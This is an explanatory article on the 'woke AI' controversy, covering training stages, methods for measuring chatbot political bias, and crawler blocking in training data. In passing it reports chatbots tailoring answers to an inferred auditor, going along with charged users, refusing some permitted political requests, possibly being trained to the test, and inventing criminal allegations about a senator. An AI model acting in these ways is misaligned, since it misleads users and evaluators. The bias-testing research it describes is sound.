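# "Woke AI": content moderation, ideological bias in training data, and the proposed remedies

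## The dispute and the training process behind it

"Woke AI" is a label that critics, most of them American conservatives, give to artificial-intelligence systems that they say favour progressive views. They aim it mainly at chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. "Woke" started as African-American slang and became, among its opponents, a dismissive word for left-wing ideas about race, sex and gender. It has no technical meaning when applied to software. Becher (2025), in *Is Your Chatbot Really ‘Woke’?*, quotes Monika Malik, an AI engineer at AT&T, who calls the term "a political frame".

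Complaints under this label range from mockery of a single silly refusal to charges of organised censorship. In its strongest form the argument describes a process with four steps:

1. Social-media platforms remove or bury some views, so the public web holds less conservative writing than conservatives produced.
2. AI developers copy text from that web and filter it again before a model learns from it, and the filters discard still more from the right.
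3. Paid raters score the model's answers under company policies. They reward progressive answers, and the model learns to give them.
4. When the finished chatbot replies to a user, hidden instructions and automatic filters shape or block what it would otherwise have written.

Critics tend to focus on one stage of the process at a time. Luis Cornelio of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, blames the training text. In *Mainstream AI Models Being Called Out For Leftwing Bias* (2026), a report by the Texas radio station WOAI, he says that chatbots are "plagued with left-wing ideology" because they learn from "very specific sources". Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* quotes Elon Musk complaining of "so much woke content on the internet". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blames company staff who write policies and build them into the systems. These complaints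 are harder to answer together than separately, because a small tilt at each stage could add up to a large one that nobody intended, and the user would see only the final reply.

### From social media to chatbots

Conservatives had spent much of the previous decade accusing Facebook, Twitter and YouTube of silencing right-wing voices, and they extended the accusation to chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that users were coaxing racist and sexist replies out of the company's tools and then taking offence at them. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, replied that the danger of "training AI to be woke – in other words, lie" was deadly (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*).

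Wider notice followed in January 2023 with an article by Nate Hochman, National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. Hochman and other users had asked ChatGPT for short pieces of political writing, and the article compared what came back:

| ChatGPT refused | ChatGPT complied |
|---|---|
| A story in which Donald Trump beats Joe Biden in 2020 | A story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump |
| A story about how Trump lost because of voter fraud | A story about how Stacey Abrams lost the 2018 race for governor of Georgia because of voter suppression |
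| A story about how Biden is corrupt | An account of how Trump is corrupt |

Hochman acknowledged that not all the right-wing premises were correct, but objected to a double standard and saw it as an extension of the platforms' crackdowns on "misinformation" to a new product. Comparing matched requests is a sound method, and researchers have since used it in much larger tests. A few hand-picked pairs are weaker evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. The paired requests were also not always equivalent. Many people believed that fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election, whereas a story about a Clinton presidency was unlikely to fool anyone. The different responses to the corruption pair are harder to explain without a double standard.

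Within weeks, OpenAI conceded in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that many of the concerns about biased or objectionable output were valid and had uncovered real limitations. In April 2023, Musk told Fox News that ChatGPT was learning to be "politically correct" and announced plans for a rival, a "maximum truth-seeking AI" (Fortune, 2023). Those plans led to the chatbot Grok.

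Andreessen joined in in June 2023 with an essay urging readers not to let "the thought police suppress A.I." (Fortune, 2023). The best-known example behind the complaint came in early 2024, when Gemini's image generator depicted America's Founding Fathers as racially diverse. In an interview that December, Andreessen argued that AI companies had watched social media become a "censorship machine" over a decade and had decided to build their own from the start, according to UnHerd (2024). David Sacks, then Trump's pick for AI czar, shared a clip of the interview with the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again", which MRC Free Speech America (2024) reported with approval.

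In March 2025 House Republicans subpoenaed leading AI developers to find out whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. In July Missouri's Republican attorney general also opened an investigation. On 23 July President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs agencies to buy only language models that satisfy principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Roose points out that the parties had reversed roles. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024, Republicans had challenged Democratic officials for pressuring private platforms over what users could post.

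### How developers make a chatbot

To judge the four-step argument, a reader needs to know what happens at each stage of production, because each complaint concerns a different one.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers gather an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and remove some documents, a step known as data filtering. The model then practises predicting the next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI gives the example of finishing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Over billions of sentences the model picks up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, along with some of the biases in those sentences. What it learns about a view depends on how often the view occurs in the text and what surrounds it there, because nobody tells the model which opinions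 are right. Platform removals and data filtering can therefore affect a model only by changing the text available at this stage.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Levin (2023) notes in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* that the training text ranges from scientific journals to neo-Nazi message boards, and that a model released in this state could abuse minorities or recommend bleach for a stomach ache.

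Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Fortune (2022) described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model first learned to imitate a few tens of thousands of human-written answers. It then produced two replies to the same request, and a human reviewer picked the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies as a reviewer would, and they adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. The reviewers follow company guidelines. OpenAI's examples include a narrow rule (do not complete requests for illegal content) and a broad one (avoid taking a position on controversial topics). No guideline covers every question, so the chatbot generalises from the cases that reviewers have judged. A slight preference in the ratings could therefore spread to political questions that no reviewer ever saw, which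 is why the critics' third step deserves attention.

Once the chatbot is in service, its operator can place a system prompt ahead of every user's message, with written instructions about tone, limits and subjects to avoid. Users normally do not see it. A separate filter may check the finished reply and block it. The operator can change the prompt or the filter quickly because neither alters the model, whereas correcting a fault in the pretraining text can mean retraining the model at great expense.

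A trained model therefore reflects the opinions of several groups. A speaker at the OpenAI Forum listed them as the people who wrote the internet text it was trained on, the crowd workers who gave feedback, and the developers.

### Three meanings of "moderation"

Both sides use the word "moderation" loosely to cover three activities. On a platform, it means removing, restricting or down-ranking what users post. When Facebook deletes a post, for example, the author loses an audience. For training data, it means leaving a document out of the collection. The document stays online, and its author will probably never find out. For a chatbot, it means refusing a request or blocking a reply, which affects the person asking.

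Evidence about one of these activities is weak evidence about the others. Hochman's examples all concern chatbot output. A model that can write about a Clinton victory has surely read enough about Trump to write about a Trump victory too, so its refusal to do so suggests post-training or a filter. The refusal is not evidence of what Twitter deleted. If conservative text were missing from the training data, the model would more likely give thin or garbled accounts of conservative arguments, even when a user asked for them directly. *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a newsletter essay that goes through the production process stage by stage, similarly observes that if a political view is present in the training data at all, a user can often get it out of the model by asking, unless a later stage suppresses it.

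Distinguishing the three activities also clarifies Andreessen's comparison with social media. He claims that AI companies copied the platforms' practices, which could be true even if the platforms' deletions had not affected any training dataset.

### Deliberate and inherited bias

Andreessen claims the bias is deliberate. "It's 100% intentional", he said in the 2024 interview, adding that most people who work at these companies agree with the left. A model can also inherit bias without anyone deciding to favour one side, either by absorbing it from text or as a by-product of training for some other purpose. Musk's complaint about woke content online describes inherited bias. His complaint does not depend on platform moderation, because the web would lean left if people on the left had written more of it.

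Levin gives the most detailed account of how political bias might arise as an unintended by-product of training. On far-right forums, slurs and threats appear next to praise of Trump and links to ordinary conservative websites. Levin says far-left writers seldom use such openly hateful language on the public web, and those who do seldom praise Joe Biden alongside it. Raters then teach the model to avoid toxic text. Because the model has only statistical associations to go by, it also learns to avoid whatever tends to accompany the slurs, including mainstream conservative subjects. Levin presents this as a conjecture, and its most direct support is weak. When a user pressed ChatGPT on why it would not write an admiring poem about Trump, it replied that people widely associated Trump with hate speech, but a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is also generated text and may have little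 to do with the cause.

Governments may be another source of bias. The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. A chatbot could behave this way even if the company that made it did not share those leaders' aims.

How much of the bias is deliberate remains in dispute. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), a report by NPR, cites AI scholars who say there is no proof that any major company designed its chatbot to give liberal answers. OpenAI told its reviewers not to favour any political group and called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. This is good evidence of the company's intent but poor evidence of how its chatbot behaved. Brookings' *Is the politicization of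 generative AI inevitable?* argues instead that chatbots have leaned liberal, "sometimes deliberately so", though it attributes the Gemini images to a possible overcorrection for racial bias. An overcorrection is hard to classify as either deliberate or accidental, because the developers chose the aim but did not intend the absurd result.

Deliberate steering is easier at some stages of development than at others. *How to Prevent Woke AI* rates a developer's ability to manipulate output as moderate in pretraining, where text is too valuable to discard freely, and as high in post-training, system prompts and output filters. Its author admits that the ratings rest largely on intuition. They are consistent with how these methods work, since a system prompt is a page of plain instructions, while the effect of dropping a million documents is hard to foresee. Intent also matters legally, because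 the executive order directs developers not to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments and addresses unintended bias less directly.

### The case against the label

Opponents of the "woke AI" charge argue that a base model needs safeguards to stop it from producing slurs, harassment and dangerous advice, and that any such safeguards will sometimes affect its responses about politics. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told NPR that most of the examples conservatives cite are refusals "to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims". Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution added that some people regard well-established scientific facts as left-wing. On this view, the safeguards exist to prevent discrimination and error, and critics have labeled them partisan. The journalist Matthew Gault argued in Vice in 2023 that conservatives were seeing the result of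 years of work to reduce machine-learning systems' well-documented bias against minorities.

This reply explains some examples well. Hochman had also asked for a story about why the water was turning frogs gay, and refusing that request is weak evidence of bias against conservatism. The reply is less convincing for the Biden and Trump corruption requests, since neither asked for a slur or a scientific falsehood.

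In National Review (2023), Hochman replied to Gault and others by accepting that AI systems cannot be neutral about values and shifting the argument to who should choose those values. Hochman contrasted ChatGPT's unqualified statement that transgender women are women with a May 2022 Pew poll, in which 60 per cent of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether a person is a man or a woman, and 38 per cent said that a person's gender can differ from that sex. Majorities do not settle whether ChatGPT was right, but the poll does show that a company had given one answer to a question on which its customers were divided. A defence based on preventing factual error does not cover that case.

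### What the argument requires

The critics' full argument depends on several separate claims. Platforms must have removed more conservative than progressive writing, and those removals must have kept enough posts out of the training data to matter. Developers' filters must also discard right-leaning documents more often than left-leaning ones of similar quality. If the filters mostly catch spam and abuse, and abuse is more common in one side's forums, critics and defenders will interpret the same numbers in opposite ways.

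If the claim about raters is right, a chatbot will lean further left than its base model on questions of value as well as fact. If the claim about filters and hidden instructions is right, the chatbot will treat matching requests from left and right differently, repeatedly and across many topics.

The effects also have to persist from one training stage to the next. Post-training could remove a political bias in the pretraining text, or create one where none existed. The critics may therefore be right about chatbots but wrong about the cause. Even if platforms deleted almost nothing of importance to training, a chatbot could treat the two parties differently because of how people rated its answers. All of this assumes that the finished chatbots lean left, which depends on what they are compared with. A reply that is to the left of the average American voter may be in the middle of the text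 on the web, and on some questions it may simply be correct.

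## How a chatbot's political lean is measured

Researchers use four main methods to test whether finished chatbots lean left. They give the chatbot a multiple-choice political quiz, ask it open questions and classify the arguments in its answers, show its answers to people from both parties, or send it matching requests from left and right and compare the replies. Each method defines the centre differently, so a score from one does not convert into a score from another.

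### Forced-choice questionnaires

The best-known quiz is the Political Compass, a website that presents 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The site uses weighted sums of the answers to produce an economic score, from left (negative) to right (positive), and a social score, from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). To test a chatbot, a researcher pastes in each statement with its four options, usually with an instruction to pick one.

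Zero is the midpoint of the quiz, but the average voter in a given country would not necessarily score zero. Brookings also gave chatbots the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which compares each result with the wider population. Voting-advice quizzes compare the chatbot with real parties instead. They consist of policy statements on which parties or candidates have taken a position, and the researcher looks for the party whose answers are closest to the chatbot's. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news release, describes a study in which Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 general election. The models scored in the centre or to the left of it. The Danish centre may be well to the left of the American one, so the result is weak evidence of how American voters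 would see the same models.

The early left-libertarian findings came from quizzes of these kinds. The researcher David Rozado posted results in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues, using mainly Dutch and German voting-advice quizzes, reported that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Motoki et al. (2023) shuffled the Compass statements into 100 random orders and also found a lean to the left. The Washington Post, Forbes and Politico covered their paper. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, later counted twelve articles that had used the Compass on language models. All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and only five tested anything else, so their findings largely concern a single model family.

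Ten of the twelve articles had pushed the model to choose one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models without that push. Even the most compliant model failed to pick an option on about a quarter of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, nearly all included a statement that the model could not hold opinions, and 63 included arguments for both sides. The researchers then added pressure, up to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Under pressure, GPT-3.5 usually picked an option, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The researchers argued that a choice made only under this sort of pressure is poor evidence of how a model behaves by default.

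Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, a shift larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's 2020 chart. In a further experiment, they asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements and did not go the other way on any. About two thirds of its changes on economic statements were towards the right.

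Yet both models in the wording experiment, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mistral 7B, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every paraphrase in the multiple-choice format. For these two models, the direction of the measured lean was therefore fairly steady, but its size varied widely. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass on similar grounds. It concedes that fixed choices miss much of what a model would write freely, but argues that they provide a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across many different quizzes.

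Agreement across quizzes is weaker evidence if the quizzes share a flaw, and researchers have identified two possible flaws. The first is that some models may tend to agree with whatever they read, which would make them look left-wing on a quiz with many left-wing statements. When Hartmann's team negated the Compass statements, GPT-3.5 moved substantially towards the centre, though it stayed on the left. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, reversed a set of yes/no questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, and most models' responses shifted in ways that the new wording could not easily explain. They suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. The second possible flaw is that language models adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture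 Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, conclude that standard questionnaires partly measure this tendency. A model that infers it is answering an academic researcher may give the answers such a person would like.

Rozado's larger 2024 study gave eleven orientation tests to 24 models, and 23 of them leaned left. The makers of the other model had deliberately tuned it to the right. In *AI Transparency*, a report for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) cite this figure first as evidence of systematic left-wing bias. They ran no test of their own, but Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* presented the report as a discovery and quoted Burtell on "what we found". The figure describes models from early 2024 or before, so it is no evidence about the chatbots of 2026. In *Measuring Political Preferences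 in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado accepts that orientation tests have calibration biases and that forced choice is a further problem.

### Open questions coded for left and right arguments

A tester can avoid the fixed menu by asking about an issue, letting the model reply in its own words, and then labelling the reply according to whether it contains left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Washington Post did this with six chatbots in June 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

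| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a right-only answer once. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and it presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

This method depends heavily on which questions the tester picks and on what counts as the right-wing answer. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, and it scored higher for balance as a result. Most Republicans would not describe conquest as their position. A model that rejects it outright gets a lower neutrality score, even though it agrees with voters in both parties.

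*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication on the web forum LessWrong, also objects to the Post's instructions to the models, which required answers of no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Few users would ask for this. The replication reran the test on two of the models and removed these conditions one at a time. In the last step it also dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

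| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

When the replication used the Post's instructions, it obtained figures close to the published ones (38.0 per cent for Claude), so the fall comes from the changed conditions. An AI judge agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels, which supports the Post's scoring. The original test was small, however, with only 30 answers per model, and a single answer separates Claude from Grok in the Post's ranking.

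A word limit explains why a model would give only one side, but not why GPT-5.5 picked the left side two dozen times and the right side once. Badly chosen questions account for some of that imbalance, but the replication found a lean even after removing them. Its judges, the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the final set of answers for subtler signs of preference, such as which arguments came last or had better evidence. By that standard, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, against 29.5 per cent of Claude's. The judges placed 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers somewhere left of centre, but only 10.5 per cent solidly on the left. The Post's headline figure was thus a poor guide to how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use, though it correctly indicated a lean to the left.

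### Ratings by readers from both parties

In both methods above, the researcher or quiz writer decides what counts as left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, let the public decide. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Respondents compared two answers to the same question and judged their slant, making 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

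According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly every model as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and readers, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them.

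The Democrats' ratings are the most telling part of this study, because people usually notice slant less readily when it favours their own side. If only Republicans had complained of a slant towards Democrats, the explanation could be that partisans dislike answers they disagree with.

Still, the study measured perceptions. A reader may mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one, or miss a slant that comes from what the answer left out. Westwood and colleagues doubt that readers mistaking accuracy for partisanship explains their results, because they chose questions that depend mostly on values and because people of all affiliations saw slant across many topics. They recommend perceived slant as one criterion among several. The raters were also Americans in 2025, and Canadians, or Americans ten years later, might judge the same answers quite differently.

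### Paired-prompt tests

A paired-prompt test does on a large scale what Nate Hochman did by hand in 2023 with stories about Trump and Clinton. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies.

An invented example shows how the grading works. A tester asks a chatbot for an essay arguing that the Democrats have the better healthcare policy and, in a separate conversation, for one arguing that the Republicans do. The chatbot writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats. For the Republicans it writes four bullet points and adds that many experts disagree. The grader checks three things:

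- **Refusals.** The chatbot attempted both essays, so it has refused neither.
- **Opposing perspectives.** The Republican essay mentions the other side and the Democratic one does not, so one reply out of two counts.
- **Even-handedness.** The replies differ in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so the pair fails.

Suppose the tester marks each pair as a pass or a fail, and 1,215 of the 1,350 pairs pass. The chatbot's even-handedness score is then 1,215 divided by 1,350, or 90 per cent. The healthcare pair is one of the 135 failures.

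In Anthropic's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic treats these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 followed with 89 per cent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last with 66. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9 per cent.

These scores don't show which side a model favours. The healthcare pair would also have failed if the Republicans had received the three paragraphs and the Democrats the bullet points. Llama 4's 66 per cent shows that it often treated the two sides unequally, but finding out which side it treated worse would require a separate count of the failures. A low even-handedness score is therefore not proof of left-wing bias, though some people cite it as such.

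Anthropic also tested the models under different conditions. It ran its Claude models with their usual system prompt, which it had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no system prompt. It acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. This difference may explain some of GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini ranked first without a system prompt.

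Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals' models, which invites suspicion of bias, so it had GPT-5 grade a sample of the replies as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent among human graders in a similar exercise. Some of that agreement is to be expected because most pairs of replies pass. Two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' overall scores for the models is better evidence that they agree.

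OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) extends the idea from two versions of a request to five. For each of 100 topics, the company wrote one neutral question, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged question from each side. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each reply separately from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grades covered five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as a standard also scored above zero.

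Most of the bias appeared in replies to charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative ones. This suggests that the models were more likely to go along with an angry progressive than with an angry conservative, but the two sets of questions also differed in more than their politics, and some of the gap could come from how provocative each question was. On immigration, the liberal question referred to "racist border militarization" and dying children, while the conservative one described the country as "being invaded" and proposed using the military.

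OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 per cent of political responses. OpenAI wrote the definition, built the test and supplied the grader. It also says that it uses evaluations of this kind to train its models, so a falling score may partly reflect training for the test.

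### Why tests rank the same model differently

Some rankings recur across methods. Google's models seemed the most neutral to American readers in 2025, scored highest in Anthropic's test and presented both sides most often in the Post's. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted to readers, ranked fifth of six in Anthropic's test and last in the Post's. Each team tested different versions of the models, but the similar rankings from three different methods suggest that they measure something real.

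Between those extremes, chatbots' ranking depends on what the tester measures. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 scored a point higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on even-handedness, but it acknowledged opposing views in 34 per cent of the same replies, against 46 per cent for Opus 4.1. A chatbot that writes an equally fierce essay for each party is perfectly even-handed even if neither essay mentions the other side. A reader commenting on the LessWrong replication pointed out that a model could always give both sides' arguments but always choose the left-wing policy when made to pick one. Such a model would do well in the Post's test and land far to the left on the Political Compass.

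The same mechanism may explain apparently conflicting results for newer models. OpenAI's figures show less bias in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, while another comment on the replication reports that GPT-5.6 is the furthest left of current models on the Compass and GPT-4o among the most moderate. The comment is weak evidence and concerns a later version than GPT-5. But OpenAI's grader penalises a model for volunteering opinions, and the Compass requires answers even from models that tend not to give opinions, so a company could improve on one measure without moving on the other.

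A model that takes a strong left-wing position on abortion and a strong right-wing position on taxes will have an average score near the centre, close to that of a model that is moderate on both. Anthropic gives every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. A test with more questions on immigration and fewer on energy could change the models' ranking even if the models themselves stayed the same.

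### Political lean and factual error

Every score described so far compares a model with the midpoint of a quiz, a set of parties, a panel of readers, or its own reply to the opposite request, and none compares it with the facts. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup polls cited by The Decoder. That puts both models to the left of the American public, but it doesn't make them wrong, because the polls measure what people want and no experiment could show that they ought to want it. GPT-5.5 also backed single-payer healthcare, which is a left-wing position in the United States but one that many conservatives in other English-speaking countries accept, according to the replication.

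On some questions, the evidence favors one party's current position. The replication gives the example of tariffs. Economists have ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it approvingly. A model that repeats this evidence now scores as left-leaning because the party has changed its position. Telling the model to present both sides as equally strong would improve its score but make its answer worse. A test that only counts arguments cannot distinguish this false balance from fairness.

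Factual errors need to be counted separately from political slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found a 90 per cent failure rate on election questions, but that figure combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it cannot show how often the chatbots were slanted.

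A chatbot's error can also harm a politician without being evidence of a political lean. Burtell and Mahmood describe how one of Google's models invented criminal allegations against the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and set them during an election campaign she never ran. To show that the model was biased against Republicans as well as unreliable, a tester would have to ask it the same question about many senators from both parties and count how often it invented a crime for each.

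## What moderation and filtering remove from training text

The first two steps of the critics' argument concern text missing from a model's training data, either because a platform deleted it or because a developer filtered it out. Researchers have measured several ways text goes missing but have seldom sorted the missing text by political viewpoint.

### Deleted posts and Reddit votes

Nobody appears to have measured how much conservative or progressive writing the platforms' deletions kept out of a training collection. Outsiders cannot easily count posts they can no longer see, but they can ask how much social-media text the collections held. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compiles figures for older models. Forums, social media and other conversations supplied half of the text for Google's PaLM and 2 per cent for Meta's first LLaMA, and had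 no separate share in GPT-3. Deletions by Facebook or Twitter could therefore have affected one model a good deal and another hardly at all.

The closest evidence concerns state control of the media. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight, Yang and colleagues describe research in Nature on why a chatbot may answer the same political question very differently in two languages. They trace part of the difference to state control of the media, which shapes the text available for training. Control over what people publish can therefore affect a model's answers. But the finding does not apply straightforwardly to Facebook, because a state that runs newspapers also adds its own text and has far more power over a country's media than a platform has over posts.

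Reddit has influenced training data more directly. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 43 per cent of Reddit users identified as liberal in 2016 and 19 per cent as conservative. It also examines OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the GPT-2 collection, whose ten most common sources include the BBC, The Guardian, The Washington Post, The New York Times, HuffPost and CNN. The Daily Mail, in ninth place, is the only one of the ten with a plainly conservative editorial line. However, no site supplied more than 1.5 per cent of the documents, and much of the rest was sport, technology news and blogs.

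A later version of this collection made up 22 per cent of GPT-3's training data, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). A left-leaning crowd therefore helped choose what an important early model was trained on, and this did not require anyone to delete conservative articles.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Most web text reaches developers through crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website's owner can place a file called robots.txt on the site to tell a named crawler to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but tests have found that the file does stop the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers rely on. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey these files, and many publishers then blocked it.

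Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the files and compared sites in two ways. They sorted news outlets by editorial line, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They also sorted a broader set of sites by audience, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter.

| Share of sites blocking GPTBot | Centre | Left | Right |
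|---|---|---|---|
| By editorial line (3,668 news outlets) | 58.0% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| By audience (about 15,200 sites) | 18.5% | 7.3% | 7.0% |

Left-leaning news outlets blocked the crawler nearly five times as often as right-leaning ones. When sites were sorted by their audience's politics instead, the left and right blocked it at the same rate. In both comparisons, those in the centre blocked it most often.

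A wider gap appears in PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release on research by the public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group. The firm's researchers checked whether 153 American news and political sites blocked each of 27 crawlers. Centre-left sites explicitly blocked a crawler in about 32 per cent of cases, roughly eight times the conservative rate. The median centre-left outlet blocked all seven of the most important crawlers, while the median conservative outlet blocked none. The sample is small, and its "centre-left" outlets are a different group from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's "left" outlets.

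News sites seem to block AI crawlers mainly for commercial reasons. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* quotes a publisher who says that most do so because AI companies will not pay for content. Of the 50 biggest news sites in its analysis, only eight allowed Anthropic's training crawler and nine allowed Common Crawl's. Reputable outlets have more reason to hold out for payment. Fast Company Middle East reports on a study of about 4,000 sites in which about 60 per cent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

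All this runs against the critics' account, because blocking by publishers should reduce the share of new training text that comes from the centre and centre-left. However, when Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified documents for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they found more left-leaning than right-leaning ones in every collection they sampled. Some commentators have therefore overstated the point. Jessica González, co-head of the advocacy group Free Press, concludes in Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* that models are "disproportionately trained on biased, low-fact and right-leaning sources", but the Dewey Square researchers counted permissions to crawl, not documents in a collection.

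Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a collection built from Common Crawl. Highly partisan sources on both sides gained ground there, but which side gained more differs between the paper's two comparisons. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share from the partisan right grew by 28.8 per cent and that from the partisan left by 18.6 per cent. Between the periods before and after 2023, the left grew by 54.6 per cent and the right by 43.5 per cent, while balanced sources shrank by 11.3 per cent. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused either change.

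Blocking GPTBot cannot explain the first complaints about ChatGPT, which came months before GPTBot's announcement. A new robots.txt file also does not erase old copies. FineWeb-Edu is an educational subset of FineWeb, and more than 20 per cent of the text it took from the web before 2024 came from pages that are now closed to Common Crawl. Developers who train on older snapshots still get that text.

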